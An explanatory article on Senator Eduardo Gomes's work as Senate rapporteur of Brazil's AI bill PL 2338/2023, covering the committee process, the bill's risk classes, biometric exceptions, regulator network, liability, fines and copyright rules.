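# Eduardo Gomes as Senate rapporteur of Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

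## Eduardo Gomes, his committee and his stated aims

Eduardo Gomes is a Brazilian senator for the northern state of Tocantins and a member of the Liberal Party. From August 2023 to December 2024 he was the Senate's rapporteur for Bill 2338/2023, which would give Brazil its first general law on artificial intelligence. Brazilians call it PL 2338, where PL stands for *projeto de lei* ("bill"), though Gomes's party has the same initials. The Senate passed his version of the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025.

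A rapporteur (*relator*) examines a bill for a committee or for the full house. He recommends approval or rejection, rules on other members' amendments, and may offer a substitute text (*substitutivo*), which is a full rewrite of the bill. If most of the committee agrees with his report, it becomes the committee's opinion. If more amendments arrive after he has read the report aloud, he answers them in a supplementary opinion, which can also revise the substitute text. Gomes issued several of these opinions.

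### A negotiator's career

Senado Notícias' *Tocantins reelege Eduardo Gomes e elege Alexandre Guimarães ao Senado* (2026) outlines his career. He was born in Estância, in the north-eastern state of Sergipe. He was a councillor in Palmas, the capital of Tocantins, from 1997 to 2003, a federal deputy for three terms from 2003 to 2015, and briefly a state secretary in 2019, the year he entered the Senate. Tocantins re-elected him on 4 October 2026, when he was 60, for a term from 2027 to 2035. The article lists regional development, public administration, education and the economy as his subjects in the Senate, and does not mention AI.

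His experience in getting measures through Congress did more to prepare him for the AI bill. In October 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro made him government leader in Congress, the president's representative before the legislature. Gomes, who then belonged to another party, the MDB, replaced the deputy Joice Hasselmann, as Congresso em Foco's *Senador do MDB substitui Joice como líder do governo no Congresso* reported. He had been deputy leader, and he said in Congresso em Foco's *Crise do PSL não deve afetar pauta, diz novo líder do governo* that he learned of the promotion only when Bolsonaro called him in to talk.

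He said he held the post for three years and three months. He recalled it at the AI committee's meeting on 9 July 2024, transcribed in Senado Federal's *21ª* (2024), because he thought it showed how such laws get passed. He said Congress had created the data protection authority (ANPD) and written data protection into the constitution without any fuss, with support from the left-wing parties then in opposition.

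By 2024 Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was president again, and Gomes's side had gone from government to opposition. Gomes told the committee that he acted as an opposition member on the Senate floor but not as rapporteur. Senators on both sides seem to have accepted the distinction. Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, praised him as someone who listens and tries to build a synthesis. Marcos Rogério, a critic of the bill from Gomes's own party, liked that the rapporteur was not too attached to his own report. The gazette of 2 February 2025 lists Gomes as First Vice-President of the Senate (Senado Federal, 2025).

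### How the bill reached him

The Chamber of Deputies approved PL 21/2020, a bill by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck that consisted mostly of principles, and sent it to the Senate. On 17 February 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists to help draft a substitute text on AI. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, led the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was among its leading members. It finished on 8 December 2022, after 295 days by Gomes's count. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, turned its draft into a new bill, PL 2338, which he filed under his own name on 3 May 2023.

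In August 2023 the Senate created a Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (CTIA) to examine the jurists' work and any other bills on the subject. Carlos Viana of the Podemos party chaired it, but the vice-chair, Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, presided over most of the hearings. According to the bill's procedural record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, Gomes received the bill on 23 August 2023, eight days after the date he gave for the committee's creation. Committee chairs designate rapporteurs in the Senate, so the choice was formally Viana's. Gomes also became rapporteur for the full Senate on 10 December 2024, the day of the final vote.

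The presidency of the Senate ordered the committee to examine PL 2338 together with other bills on related matters. There were five at first, and four more were added in February 2024. Two of the nine were removed on 26 June 2024 at the request of Senator Chico Rodrigues. Gomes proposed approving PL 2338 and declaring the remaining seven superseded (*prejudicado*), meaning that they would be dropped without a separate vote because the Senate had settled their subject in another text. The seven, including PL 21/2020, were archived on 10 December.

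Gomes gave his reasons at the meeting of 18 June 2024, transcribed in Senado Federal's *16ª* (2024). Five of the nine attached bills set out principles such as transparency, safety and freedom from discriminatory bias. He found these principles already in PL 2338, which added rules to put them into effect. The other four bills were narrower: three concerned generative AI, including the use of images of living or dead people and crimes against honour, and one concerned AI in medicine, legal practice and the courts. PL 2338 did not cover those questions, so he said he would work them into the new text where he could.

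Gomes said he had taken from PL 21/2020 its principles, which overlapped with those of the other bills, and what he called its rationale of regulatory decentralisation, under which regulators that already supervise a sector should also supervise AI there. This rationale shaped the regulatory system in his text, but it is a small part of a bill that the Chamber had already approved.

Building on PL 2338 rather than PL 21/2020 also gave the Senate the final say over amendments. Under Article 65 of the constitution, a bill that one house passes goes to the other for review and returns to the first if amended. PL 21/2020 began in the Chamber and PL 2338 in the Senate, so any changes the deputies make to Gomes's text must go back to the senators. In Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024), the transcript of the 28 November 2024 meeting, Gomes said the bill would probably go to the Chamber and return.

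### Eight texts and a disputed number of hearings

Gomes put his name to a long run of documents in 2024:

- 24 April: preliminary text, published for comment. (The procedural record shows a committee meeting that day but has no entry for the text.)
- 7 June: first report with a substitute text.
- 18 June: new report, read in committee.
- 4 July: supplementary opinion.
- 28 November: supplementary opinion.
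- 3 December: supplementary opinion.
- 5 December: supplementary opinion, which the committee approved the same day.
- 10 December: opinion for the full Senate on the last amendments.

On 28 November he tallied the work so far: 470 days since the committee's installation, one preliminary text, four reports, five extensions of the committee's term, 149 amendments and more than 2,000 pages of contributions from the public. The four reports match the entries from 7 June to 28 November. Amendment number 150 arrived later the same day. By the final vote the numbering had reached 244, including the substitute text itself as number 199.

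The Senado Federal record lists 14 committee hearings: ten between 17 October and 1 November 2023, three at the start of July 2024 and one in September. Speakers gave different totals because they counted different things. On 18 June 2024, Viana spoke of nine public hearings and Senator Fabiano Contarato of ten, the correct figure at the time, with more than 80 guests. In the same meeting, Gomes spoke of 50 hearings by the jurists, 70 more by the committee, and "more than 140" in all. He cannot have meant sittings of the committee. On the morning of 9 July, when the correct figure was 13, Viana said there had been 12 hearings. Gomes that day counted hearings and presentations separately, giving 14 hearings and 87 presentations in the committee, plus 16 speakers at a debate on the Senate floor.

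Pontes's complaint that the hearings had covered a different text matters more than the arithmetic. He pointed out that the ten hearings of 2023 discussed PL 2338 as Pacheco had filed it, and that by June 2024 Gomes's text before the committee was substantially different.

### Why and how to regulate

Gomes's texts do not always reflect his opinions. On 18 June he told the committee that, because of last-minute negotiations, he was reading out a report he did not agree with. He said some passages had gone too far and others would have to be reversed. He also said he was perfectly calm about leading "the ranking" of the report's critics. His speeches are a better guide to what he thought, though as rapporteur he was seeking votes in those too.

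Gomes read the fullest statement of his aims on 28 November 2024. He framed the problem as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a new technology is easy to control but its effects are hard to foresee, and that by the time its harms are clear, it has become expensive to change. Gomes said that regulating too early can stifle innovation and regulating too late can allow irreparable harm. He did not claim to know the right moment to regulate, and proposed a law with some fixed parts and others that could change.

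Gomes wanted the law to have a firm part, which he called a resistant core of guarantees, rights and protections. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he described a law that would concentrate on high-risk systems but apply a minimum set of rights and general duties at every level of risk. He said the law around that core should regulate the use of AI and not the technology itself. On this view, a program that ranks university applicants needs rules because it is used to make decisions about people, whatever method its developers used.

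Senator Izalci Lucas had disputed this on 9 July. He said that Article 1 regulated the technology, unlike the approach in Britain, Japan, the United States, Singapore and Europe, and that the bill would inhibit start-ups. The text that Gomes presented in November partly met the objection by excluding private, non-economic use by individuals, as well as research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions. But the principle of regulating uses rather than the technology does not hold throughout the bill. Gomes's June report had added a section on general-purpose AI, systems that can serve many different tasks, and such a system is hard to regulate only by its use when its developer cannot list the uses.

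He also opposed a single central agency for AI, which he thought could add bureaucracy without ensuring that rights were protected. He wanted existing sector regulators to handle most of the regulation, with the ANPD as coordinator, and industries to have room to organise their own good practice.

Gomes was also concerned about the speed of change. He told the committee in November that some subjects of modern life need quicker analysis and periodic regulation, and that Congress would have to find a place for such a "legislative innovation", perhaps with a change to the constitution. He did not say what the procedure would look like. His rulings on amendments in June were more concrete. He rejected one that would have stopped the competent authority from altering the lists of high-risk and prohibited systems, saying that new applications appear faster than Congress can legislate. He rejected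 another that would have set a threshold of computing power, saying that a law tied to technical specifications goes out of date.

On 28 November, Gomes called for a "first step", referring to the bill's passage through Congress, where the Chamber still had to consider it. In July, Viana said the law itself would possibly need revision within two years, and Izalci replied that it would need revision the following week.

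Like Gomes, Pontes worried that technology would outpace the law, but he wanted a law of principles. He objected to any description of high risk in the statute because what is high-risk today may be low-risk tomorrow. Gomes thought that principles alone were not enough, and that some earlier drafts had been too general and others too prescriptive.

In November, Gomes declared that there was now a clear consensus that regulation was necessary and good for everyone. In June, however, he had complained that some of those lobbying the committee had no interest in any regulation and should admit it. He asked companies and associations to attach their names to specific proposals. He also told a story about gas suppliers who once fought electric lighting with posters of electrocuted people flying through the air, and compared it with the scare stories about Pix, Brazil's instant payment system,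 which everyone now uses. He then turned directly to the late rush of amendments from groups that had already spoken at the hearings. In November he called the wider habit the syndrome of "specialists in unprecedented matters".

When the committee put off its vote on 9 July, Gomes said, "Nobody here is in a hurry to get it wrong." He also insisted that the bill was not a matter of government against opposition.

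### The risks he named

Gomes's report of 18 June begins its account of risk with systems he thought needed no special rules: software that reads printed characters, spelling checkers, antivirus programs, spam filters, and computer opponents in games. He put most AI already in daily life in or near this group, including medical diagnosis, where human supervision limits the risk.

Gomes was concerned about AI systems whose output can seriously affect a person or public debate. His examples were student selection, decisions about access to public services and benefits, and the recommendation systems of large platforms, which he said could skew political debate and shut people into groups that repeat the same ideas. He also worried that realistic synthetic images and video can enable fraud by defeating identity checks, damage reputations, and mislead enough people to affect elections. He supported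 a total ban on autonomous lethal weapons. In November he also raised biased automated decisions and the exposure of children and the elderly, and spoke of protecting authors' rights. He had a longer-term concern about work, saying in July that AI would eventually force a new kind of labour relations and that he thought this was already happening around the world.

He did not mention AI systems escaping human control, or human extinction, in any of these three meetings. He came closest in June, when he rejected an amendment that would have made AI always auxiliary to a human decision. He argued that many systems exist to act without supervision, and that some, such as those that protect electrical equipment, have to act faster than a person can react. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he agreed on 9 July with Pacheco's remark that artificial intelligence is no more dangerous than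 human stupidity, because humans feed it.

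## Risk classes and the duties that follow from them

Gomes's text classifies AI systems mainly by use. It bans some uses, sets duties for a list of high-risk ones, and places few duties on the rest. General-purpose and generative AI have separate rules because they fit this scheme badly. These provisions are in Articles 1 to 33 of the text the Senate passed, which Brazil's National Congress (2024) issued in revised form on 19 December 2024.

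### What the bill covers

Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data it receives, how to generate results that can influence a virtual, physical or real environment. The results may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In Amendment 147, Senator Rogério Carvalho proposed limiting the definition to models too complex for anyone to analyse. Gomes rejected this in his written opinion of 28 November 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, because it could narrow the law too much.

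Article 1 excludes private use, pre-release research, systems used only for national defence, and services that only provide infrastructure to store or transport data. The bill still covers tests in real conditions, so a company could test a diagnostic program on old records without following the bill, but not on patients in a working hospital.

Gomes widened the exclusions for private use and research. In the same opinion, he rejected two amendments by Izalci Lucas that would have taken design and development out of the law, saying that the law should apply to every phase of AI. These decisions are hard to reconcile, since most design and development happens before release.

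### The preliminary assessment

A preliminary assessment is a simplified self-assessment of a system's risk that a company does before selling or using the system. The jurists' draft required one for every AI system. Gomes's first text, of April 2024, also relied on self-assessment to sort systems into classes, according to Mondaq's *Senate Commission Presents Substitute for Artificial Intelligence Act*. Since 28 November the assessment has been only good practice, which a company "may" carry out under Article 12.

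Gomes rejected Amendment 135, from Senator Mecias de Jesus, which would have deleted the requirement for an assessment, on the grounds that the assessment was important for classifying risk. But he partly accepted Amendment 146, from Senator Mara Gabrilli, and made the assessment voluntary. A week later, in the committee meeting transcribed in Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024), he presented the change as a concession to economic freedom.

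Companies still have reasons to do the assessment. It can count in their favor under the article on penalties and give them priority in conformity checks. The sector regulator can also demand one, and the ANPD can reclassify a system after giving the company notice and a chance to defend itself. A company that skips the assessment still has the high-risk duties, because those depend on how people use the system, though the regulator may find out about the system later.

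Article 29 still requires the assessment for general-purpose and generative AI, as the slides in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* also note. Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to share their preliminary assessments with the sector regulator, although Article 12 does not require them to make any.

### Prohibited uses

The bill's term for what it prohibits is "excessive risk". Article 13 bans the development, deployment and use of AI systems that:

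- aim to induce people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights, or exploit people's vulnerabilities to that end;
- use people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour to judge how likely they are to commit crimes or other offences;
- aim to enable the production or spread of child sexual abuse material;
- give public authorities a universal score of people's social behaviour or personality, and so decide access to goods, services or public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way;
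- work as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention;
- identify people remotely by biometrics, in real time and in publicly accessible spaces, with four exceptions.

Developers must also take measures to prevent others from using their systems for these purposes.

Some of these bans are narrower than they look. Gomes supported a total ban on autonomous lethal weapons, but Article 1 exempts systems built and used only for national defence from the entire law. Together, the ban and the exemption would prohibit such weapons for the police and private owners but not for the armed forces.

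The ban on predicting crime is also hard to reconcile with Article 14, which lists profiling people to predict offences during official investigations as high-risk, and therefore permitted. The text does not specify which rule applies where they overlap.

The wording on child sexual abuse material changed in the last week of committee work. The text of 28 November banned any system that made such material possible, whatever the developer intended. The December version moved the ban under the heading of systems with that "purpose". The ban would therefore probably not cover an ordinary image generator that someone misuses, though its developer would still have the duty of prevention.

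### Biometric identification

The police may use real-time remote identification, such as facial recognition on street cameras, in four situations:

1. To gather evidence in a criminal inquiry or trial, with a judge's prior authorisation. There must be reasonable signs that the person took part in the crime, no other way to get the proof, and an offence that is more than minor.
2. To look for victims of crime or missing people, or to respond to a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.
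3. To catch someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge.
4. To recapture fugitives and enforce arrest warrants or other restrictive court orders.

Each use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and a public official must review the match. Public bodies must carry out an impact assessment before using biometric identification. The ban covers only real-time systems, not later searches of recorded footage.

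Gomes defended the ban against Amendment 131, which would have removed it. He said these systems produce false matches and miss true ones, especially for already marginalised groups. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups that Gomes had thanked for supporting his text, wants facial recognition for public security banned without exceptions. The coalition argues that the exceptions make the ban ineffective and that false matches especially affect Black people.

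This objection is strongest against the fourth exception. To find people with outstanding warrants in a crowd, a camera system has to check every face that passes, and there are always outstanding warrants. The police could therefore argue for permanent scanning, and only the general test of necessity could prevent it. Gomes's argument about errors also applies to the uses he allowed. The jurists' draft was stricter because it required a specific federal law as well as a judge's authorisation, and it had no exception for fugitives and warrants.

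### The high-risk list

Article 14's twelve entries cover safety devices in critical infrastructure, student selection and assessment, recruiting and managing workers, access to essential services, priority in emergency calls, the courts, autonomous vehicles, medical diagnosis and procedures, crime analysis, official investigations, emotion recognition, and border control.

Several entries on the list are conditional. Medical software counts only if there is a significant risk to physical and mental integrity, and education software only if it is a determining factor in the decision. Gomes added the education condition on 28 November so that schools could use AI for support and administration. A system is also off the list if it does not influence the decision or performs only a restricted procedural task.

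*100 IA*, a study by the Rio de Janeiro technology-policy institute ITS Rio, found no change in the list between the texts of 7 June and 4 July 2024. The largest later change came in December, when Gomes removed the systems that internet platforms use.

Regulators can add to the list under Articles 15 and 16. They must rely on at least one of ten criteria, including the potential for discrimination, how reversible the damage is, and the effects on children or vulnerable groups. They must also analyse the impact of the proposed rule, allow public participation and hear the affected industries. Sector regulators can narrow an entry in practice by specifying which uses within it do not count as high-risk.

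On 5 December Gomes argued for keeping the list open because a fixed list would make the whole risk-based model static. He said it would also give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses Congress had not foreseen, because regulators could not act on those uses later. He added that this could hurt Brazilian industry.

His reason for dropping "large scale" as a criterion is less convincing. Izalci's Amendment 104 proposed the deletion, which Gomes first rejected and then accepted on 28 November. He argued that developers train most AI systems on large volumes of data, so the criterion could create a heavy regulatory burden. But the criterion concerned large-scale *implementation*, meaning how widely people use a system. The volume of training data doesn't determine this, since a model trained on billions of documents may serve one office and a simple scoring formula may affect millions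 of people. Gabrilli had suggested a compromise, counting large scale only where there was a risk of harm. Scale can still matter indirectly, because the extent of the risk remains one of the ten criteria.

Gomes accepted that an open list gives regulators a lot of discretion. He partly accepted Amendment 172, from Mecias de Jesus, to strengthen their duty to give reasons and account for new classifications, and said he had put this in item "d" of Article 16, paragraph 5. But the revised text has only three items there, which require regulators to state the legal and administrative consequences of a classification, consider the practical difficulties of companies and public policy, and provide a transition period. The first item comes closest to what Gomes described, but a regulator could state the consequences of a decision without giving reasons for it.

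### Impact assessments and the rights of affected people

Article 25 requires an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. The developer or the organisation using the system, depending on their roles, must carry it out before the system reaches the market and update it throughout the system's life. The assessment must record the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce harm and how well those measures work. The conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets. A company that later discovers an unexpected and relevant risk must tell the regulator immediately.

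A public body must stop using a system if it finds that it can neither eliminate nor substantially reduce the risks. The same applies to companies that run public services, but the articles on impact assessments contain no such rule for other private firms. Sector regulators can relax the assessment for some companies. Gomes partly accepted ten amendments, five of them from Marcos Pontes, to remove what he called excessive requirements.

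Everyone affected by an AI system, at any level of risk, has three kinds of rights under Article 5: to know that they are interacting with AI, to privacy and data protection, and to freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination. Article 6 gives further rights only to people affected by high-risk systems:

- **Explanation:** they can ask for the reasons behind a decision, recommendation or prediction, free of charge and in simple language.
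- **Contestation:** they can challenge the result and request a review.
- **Human review:** they can have a person review the decision, subject to the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

Article 8 separately requires human supervision of high-risk systems. Companies that show this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort must adopt effective alternatives instead.

This division is much narrower than the jurists' draft, which gave rights to explanation and human participation to people affected by AI systems in general. A summary of Pontes's amendments in the 4 July opinion (Senado Federal) indicates that Gomes's July text tied the stronger rights to high-risk systems and to any system with "relevant legal effects". On 28 November Gomes dropped legal effects as a separate trigger, arguing that rules based only on risk gave more legal certainty. Someone who suffers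 a serious legal effect from an unlisted use must therefore look to other laws, such as the data protection law, for an explanation or review.

### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a software firm sells a program that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it.

1. **Scope.** The program infers a ranking from applicants' data, so it is an AI system. The firm can test it internally outside the law, but a trial on real applicants falls within it.
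2. **Preliminary assessment.** The firm may carry one out and does not have to.
3. **Prohibited uses.** Ranking applicants is legal. A feature that used personality traits to predict which applicants would steal would run into the ban on predicting crime.
4. **High risk.** Article 14, item III, lists the recruitment, screening, filtering and evaluation of candidates. The program is therefore high-risk. A tool that only converted CVs to a standard format would probably be exempt as a restricted procedural task.
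5. **Governance.** The firm must keep records, test the program, reduce discriminatory bias and give the chain the information it needs. The chain must document its own use, including the degree of human supervision, and check the results for discrimination. If it changed the program's purpose, say to choose which employees to dismiss, it would take on a developer's duties too.
6. **Impact assessment.** One must exist before the program goes on the market. The firm shares it with the regulator, and its conclusions become public.
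7. **Rights.** A rejected applicant can learn that the chain used AI, ask why the program ranked her low, contest the result and request human review.

The bill does not guarantee job applicants a detailed account of the ranking formula, because the explanation they receive must respect trade secrets. Senators separately tried, without success, to guarantee human review of automated dismissals and discipline.

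### General-purpose and generative AI

Article 4 defines generative AI as models designed to create or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Developers of general-purpose and generative systems must assess the expected risks, including any systemic risk. If there is systemic risk, Article 30 adds duties before commercial release. They must:

- describe the model and document their tests and risk management;
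- record the risks that they could not reduce;
- use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data;
- try to limit energy and resource use;
- write technical documentation and instructions that others can understand.

These duties also apply to open-source systems, though the ANPD, with the other regulators, can simplify or waive them.

"Systemic risk" means potential adverse effects from a general-purpose and generative system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The definition has no threshold for computing power, number of users or capabilities, and the developer is the first to judge whether its system poses such a risk. A chatbot company could conclude that its system does not, and would then have to complete only the initial assessment and documentation unless a regulator disagreed.

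Gomes introduced this filter in November. He also accepted Amendment 14, from Senator Alessandro Vieira, which extended the Article 30 duties for general-purpose systems to generative ones as well. This matters for a specialised image generator, which may not count as general-purpose. Gomes's explanation of the amendment suggests that the duties apply to systems of either kind, although the phrase "general-purpose and generative" could be read as requiring a system to be both.

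Four other amendments went the opposite way: 163 and 164 from Mecias de Jesus, 184 from Izalci and 198 from Laércio Oliveira. In his *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December, Gomes described them as attempts to limit the duties to high-risk systems. He rejected them, saying the text already made clear that the duties applied only where there was systemic risk. That is true of Article 30, though the preliminary assessment in Article 29 applies more widely. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, while systemic risk can exist in a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. The amendments could therefore have exempted the developer of a very widely used model until someone applied it to hiring, medicine or another listed purpose.

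### Would the lists age, and would innovation suffer?

Pontes had objected to putting high-risk uses in the statute at all, since their risk could change. The lawyers' institute IAB similarly warned, in response to the July text, that rules based on technological standards quickly become obsolete. Gomes's open list partly addresses these concerns, because regulators can add uses and exempt particular cases without Congress. But only Congress can delete one of the twelve entries. Gomes also added Article 78, which requires the regulators in the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating. Marcos Rogério had proposed a firmer rule, a review by Congress within three years.

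Izalci worried more about innovation. Gomes responded with the research exclusion, the voluntary assessment and simpler rules for some projects, including those that serve industrial or scientific policy. These seem to have satisfied Izalci, who said on 5 December that the text had dealt with his concerns and that the committee had accepted ten of his amendments, though he still expected the law to be out of date within weeks. Pontes did not speak at that meeting.

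Others thought Gomes had conceded too much. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* described the November text as a retreat from stricter duties for high-risk activities and a move towards private interests. The optional preliminary assessment and the narrower right to explanation support that description. The same flexibility has a drawback for companies, because they cannot know their exact duties until regulators write the rules.

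### How far the text departs from Europe

In his November opinion, Gomes said that his text had moved away from Europe's "precautionary" approach, which critics considered disproportionate and static. He cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a 2024 report on European competitiveness. Gomes said his own model relied much less on *ex ante* rules, which apply before release, and more on *ex post* rules, which respond to what happens afterwards.

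The bill's structure gives this claim only limited support. The law-firm memo *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called the original PL 2338 largely inspired by European legislation, and Gomes kept its main design. Like the European Union's AI Act (2024), his text has prohibited uses, a high-risk list that includes hiring, a restricted exception for real-time biometric identification, and extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European list can change too, since the European Commission can amend it. The Brazilian text requires the impact assessment and the Article 30 duties before release, and Article 3 includes precaution among the law's principles.

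Gomes's text and the European Union's act differ mainly in how much regulators can adjust. The EU justified its act partly by the need for common rules for all high-risk systems, whereas Gomes lets sector regulators relax or waive duties in their own fields. The European act also presumes systemic risk above a set amount of training computation, a kind of threshold that Gomes had rejected in June. His text could be much lighter than the European act or nearly as strict, depending on how regulators apply it.

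## Regulators, liability, copyright, work and innovation

The ANPD coordinates the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), the network of regulators to which the bill leaves many decisions. The details here follow the substitute text that Gomes presented on 3 December 2024. The changes he announced two days later concerned free expression and online platforms. On 10 December the full Senate adjusted the wording of one article, according to the Senado Federal record.

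### Who regulates what

The SIA consists of the ANPD, the sector regulators, a council for regulatory cooperation (CRIA) and a committee of experts and scientists (CECIA). Sector regulators are federal bodies such as the Central Bank, which oversees banks. The federal government decides which bodies join, and the ANPD has no hierarchical authority over them.

They divide the work as follows:

- The ANPD, together with the others, issues general binding rules on what companies must publish about their use of AI, how they assess its impact and how they report serious incidents. It can also audit high-risk systems and receive anonymous complaints.
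- Each sector regulator writes the specific rules for its own field, supervises companies there and punishes violations.
- Where an economic activity has no regulator, the ANPD does all of this itself.

Under this scheme the Central Bank would supervise a bank's credit-scoring program, within the ANPD's general rules. It is less clear who would supervise the supermarket chain's hiring program, because recruitment is not a regulated sector in the way banking is. The government could perhaps add the Ministry of Labour to its list of sector regulators. Otherwise the ANPD would supervise it.

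Gomes preferred this network to the bureaucracy of a new central agency, but he admitted that the ANPD was not ready for its role. According to the Senado Federal transcript of 28 November 2024, he told the committee that the country needed to invest in restructuring the authority and perhaps change its administrative design. His text gives the government two years to provide the resources, but most of the rules on supervision take effect when the law is published. The ANPD could therefore spend those two years coordinating the system without the resources it needs.

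In slides on the Câmara dos Deputados website, the AI researcher Dora Kaufman objected that the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which most AI applications do not involve. She suggested that ministries regulate the fields that have no regulatory agency, after training staff to do it. Her objection is stronger for general-purpose AI than for high-risk systems such as hiring, credit and medical programs, which nearly all process data about people. The ANPD can relax duties and approve codes of conduct for general-purpose AI, and would need to understand risks well beyond data protection.

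The ANPD took the opposite view in its analysis of the bill, calling itself a key authority for AI because it protects privacy and personal data. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, also welcomed the decentralised design and the choice of coordinator.

Some senators thought the ANPD would have too much power. In Amendments 156 and 160, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting its authority over unregulated activities, which the text set out in two clauses. Gomes kept the authority and reworded one of them to make clear that it filled a gap and did not overlap with other regulators' powers. Without this authority, nobody would have been clearly responsible for enforcing the law in those activities.

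Industry also wanted seats in the SIA, and Laércio Oliveira's Amendment 150 would have given three to employers' confederations. Gomes rejected it because the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent economic sectors. Days earlier, he had said that the private sector and civil society take part in his model. In the text, they do so mainly through consultation and self-regulation.

### Liability, incidents and fines

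The bill applies existing liability rules to AI rather than creating a separate regime. If the injured person is a consumer, the Consumer Protection Code applies, and it generally makes suppliers liable for defective products and services even without fault. In other cases the Civil Code and special laws apply. The Civil Code contains both fault-based liability and strict liability for activities that are risky by nature. The judge must consider the system's autonomy, its level of risk and the kind of parties involved when deciding which regime applies.

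The judge must also shift the burden of proof to the defendant when the victim is *hipossuficiente* (at a serious disadvantage in resources or knowledge) or when the way the system works makes it excessively hard for the victim to prove the case.

A rejected job applicant is not the supermarket's customer, so she would probably sue under the Civil Code. She cannot inspect the program, and the explanation she receives may leave out trade secrets. Shifting the burden of proof would therefore help her a great deal. Companies, however, can't be sure in advance whether a court will hold them strictly liable.

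Companies must report serious incidents to the sector regulator. These include risks to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights, information integrity, free expression or the democratic process. The regulator can then order measures to reverse or reduce the harm. But the duty applies only once the regulator has set a reporting deadline and defined how serious an incident must be, so a slow regulator could keep the duty from taking effect.

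In Amendment 154, Marcos Rogério proposed removing rights, information integrity, free expression and democracy from this list, arguing that the terms were too ambiguous. Gomes rejected the amendment. On 5 December he removed similar wording elsewhere but kept it here because this article deals with reporting incidents.

The possible penalties are a warning, a fine, publication of the violation, exclusion from regulatory trials for up to five years, suspension of the system, and a ban on processing certain databases. Fines are capped at R$50 million per violation "or", for private companies, up to 2% of the gross revenue, excluding taxes, of the company's group or conglomerate in Brazil in its last financial year. The wording does not make clear whether the 2% can exceed R$50 million. For a group with R$10 billion in Brazilian revenue, the maximum would be R$50 million on one reading and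 R$200 million on the other.

The minimum penalty for supplying or using a prohibited system is a fine and, for a company, also a partial or total suspension of its activities. Two details weaken these penalties. The list of penalties for public bodies leaves out fines, although some bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply specifically to public authorities. The bans also take effect 180 days after the law's publication, but the article on penalties does so only after two years.

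Gomes also rejected Amendment 173, from Mecias de Jesus, which would have barred multiple penalties for the same conduct. Under Gomes's text, a regulator only has to take earlier final penalties into account.

### Copyright from disclosure to payment

Suppose a company trains a music generator on the recordings of a Brazilian songwriter who owns the rights to them.

1. The company must publish a summary of the protected works it used, on a website that people can easily find. It can withhold trade secrets, and later regulations will determine the details.
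2. The songwriter can forbid the use of her works. If she does so only after the training, the company may still owe her damages.
3. If the company uses the works, it must pay her. She can negotiate directly or through a collective body, and she can also choose to let the company use them for free. If she negotiates directly, she does not have to wait for regulations.
4. The payment must be reasonable and proportionate. It depends on factors such as the company's size and how far the generator's output competes with her songs.

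The Câmara dos Deputados slides on the bill as passed list the same duties to disclose and pay, and the same right to refuse. The 3 December text does not explain how a songwriter should register her refusal, and it does not require the company to remove her work from a model it has already trained. It also does not set a rate or appoint anyone to settle the price, so she might have to go to court if negotiations fail.

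Payment is due only to rights holders domiciled in Brazil or in countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection. A songwriter living in the United States, for example, would be paid only if American law gave Brazilians an equivalent right.

The bill gives research organisations, museums, public archives, libraries and educational institutions a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns. They must have lawful access to the works and no commercial purpose. They may use only what they need, without harming the owners' economic interests or competing with the normal sale of the works. They must store the copies securely and cannot display or distribute the works. The exception does not cover institutions that a for-profit AI supplier controls, or that share ownership with one, so a museum's research institute partly owned by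 an AI company probably could not use it. Anyone can also mine data to combat copyright infringement.

The copyright rules fit awkwardly with the rest of the bill. Article 1 excludes research and development before release, which is when most training takes place, but the copyright section expressly covers training. On the most natural reading, the copyright duties apply once a company releases the system. A developer could still argue that the original training falls outside the bill, though the existing copyright statute would apply to it. The section does not address models trained abroad and then offered in Brazil.

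On 28 November Gomes said that developers and users should check whether AI-generated works were original. The copyright articles do not include this duty. They cover only what goes into a model, apart from a requirement that the use of people's images and voices respect their personality rights.

### Artists, senators and technology companies

Artists campaigned publicly for these rules. On 5 December Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, presented a letter supporting Gomes's report. Its signatories included the musicians Milton Nascimento, Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Marisa Monte, and the actress Fernanda Torres, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Artists also attended the floor vote. In Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), Paula Guedes of Direitos na Rede said that many digital artists were losing work to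 AI, which itself depends on human work.

Humberto Costa, a senator from the Workers' Party (PT), argued on economic grounds that AI companies should not be allowed to take creative work without paying its creators. He compared creative work to the iron that a metal industry needs as raw material.

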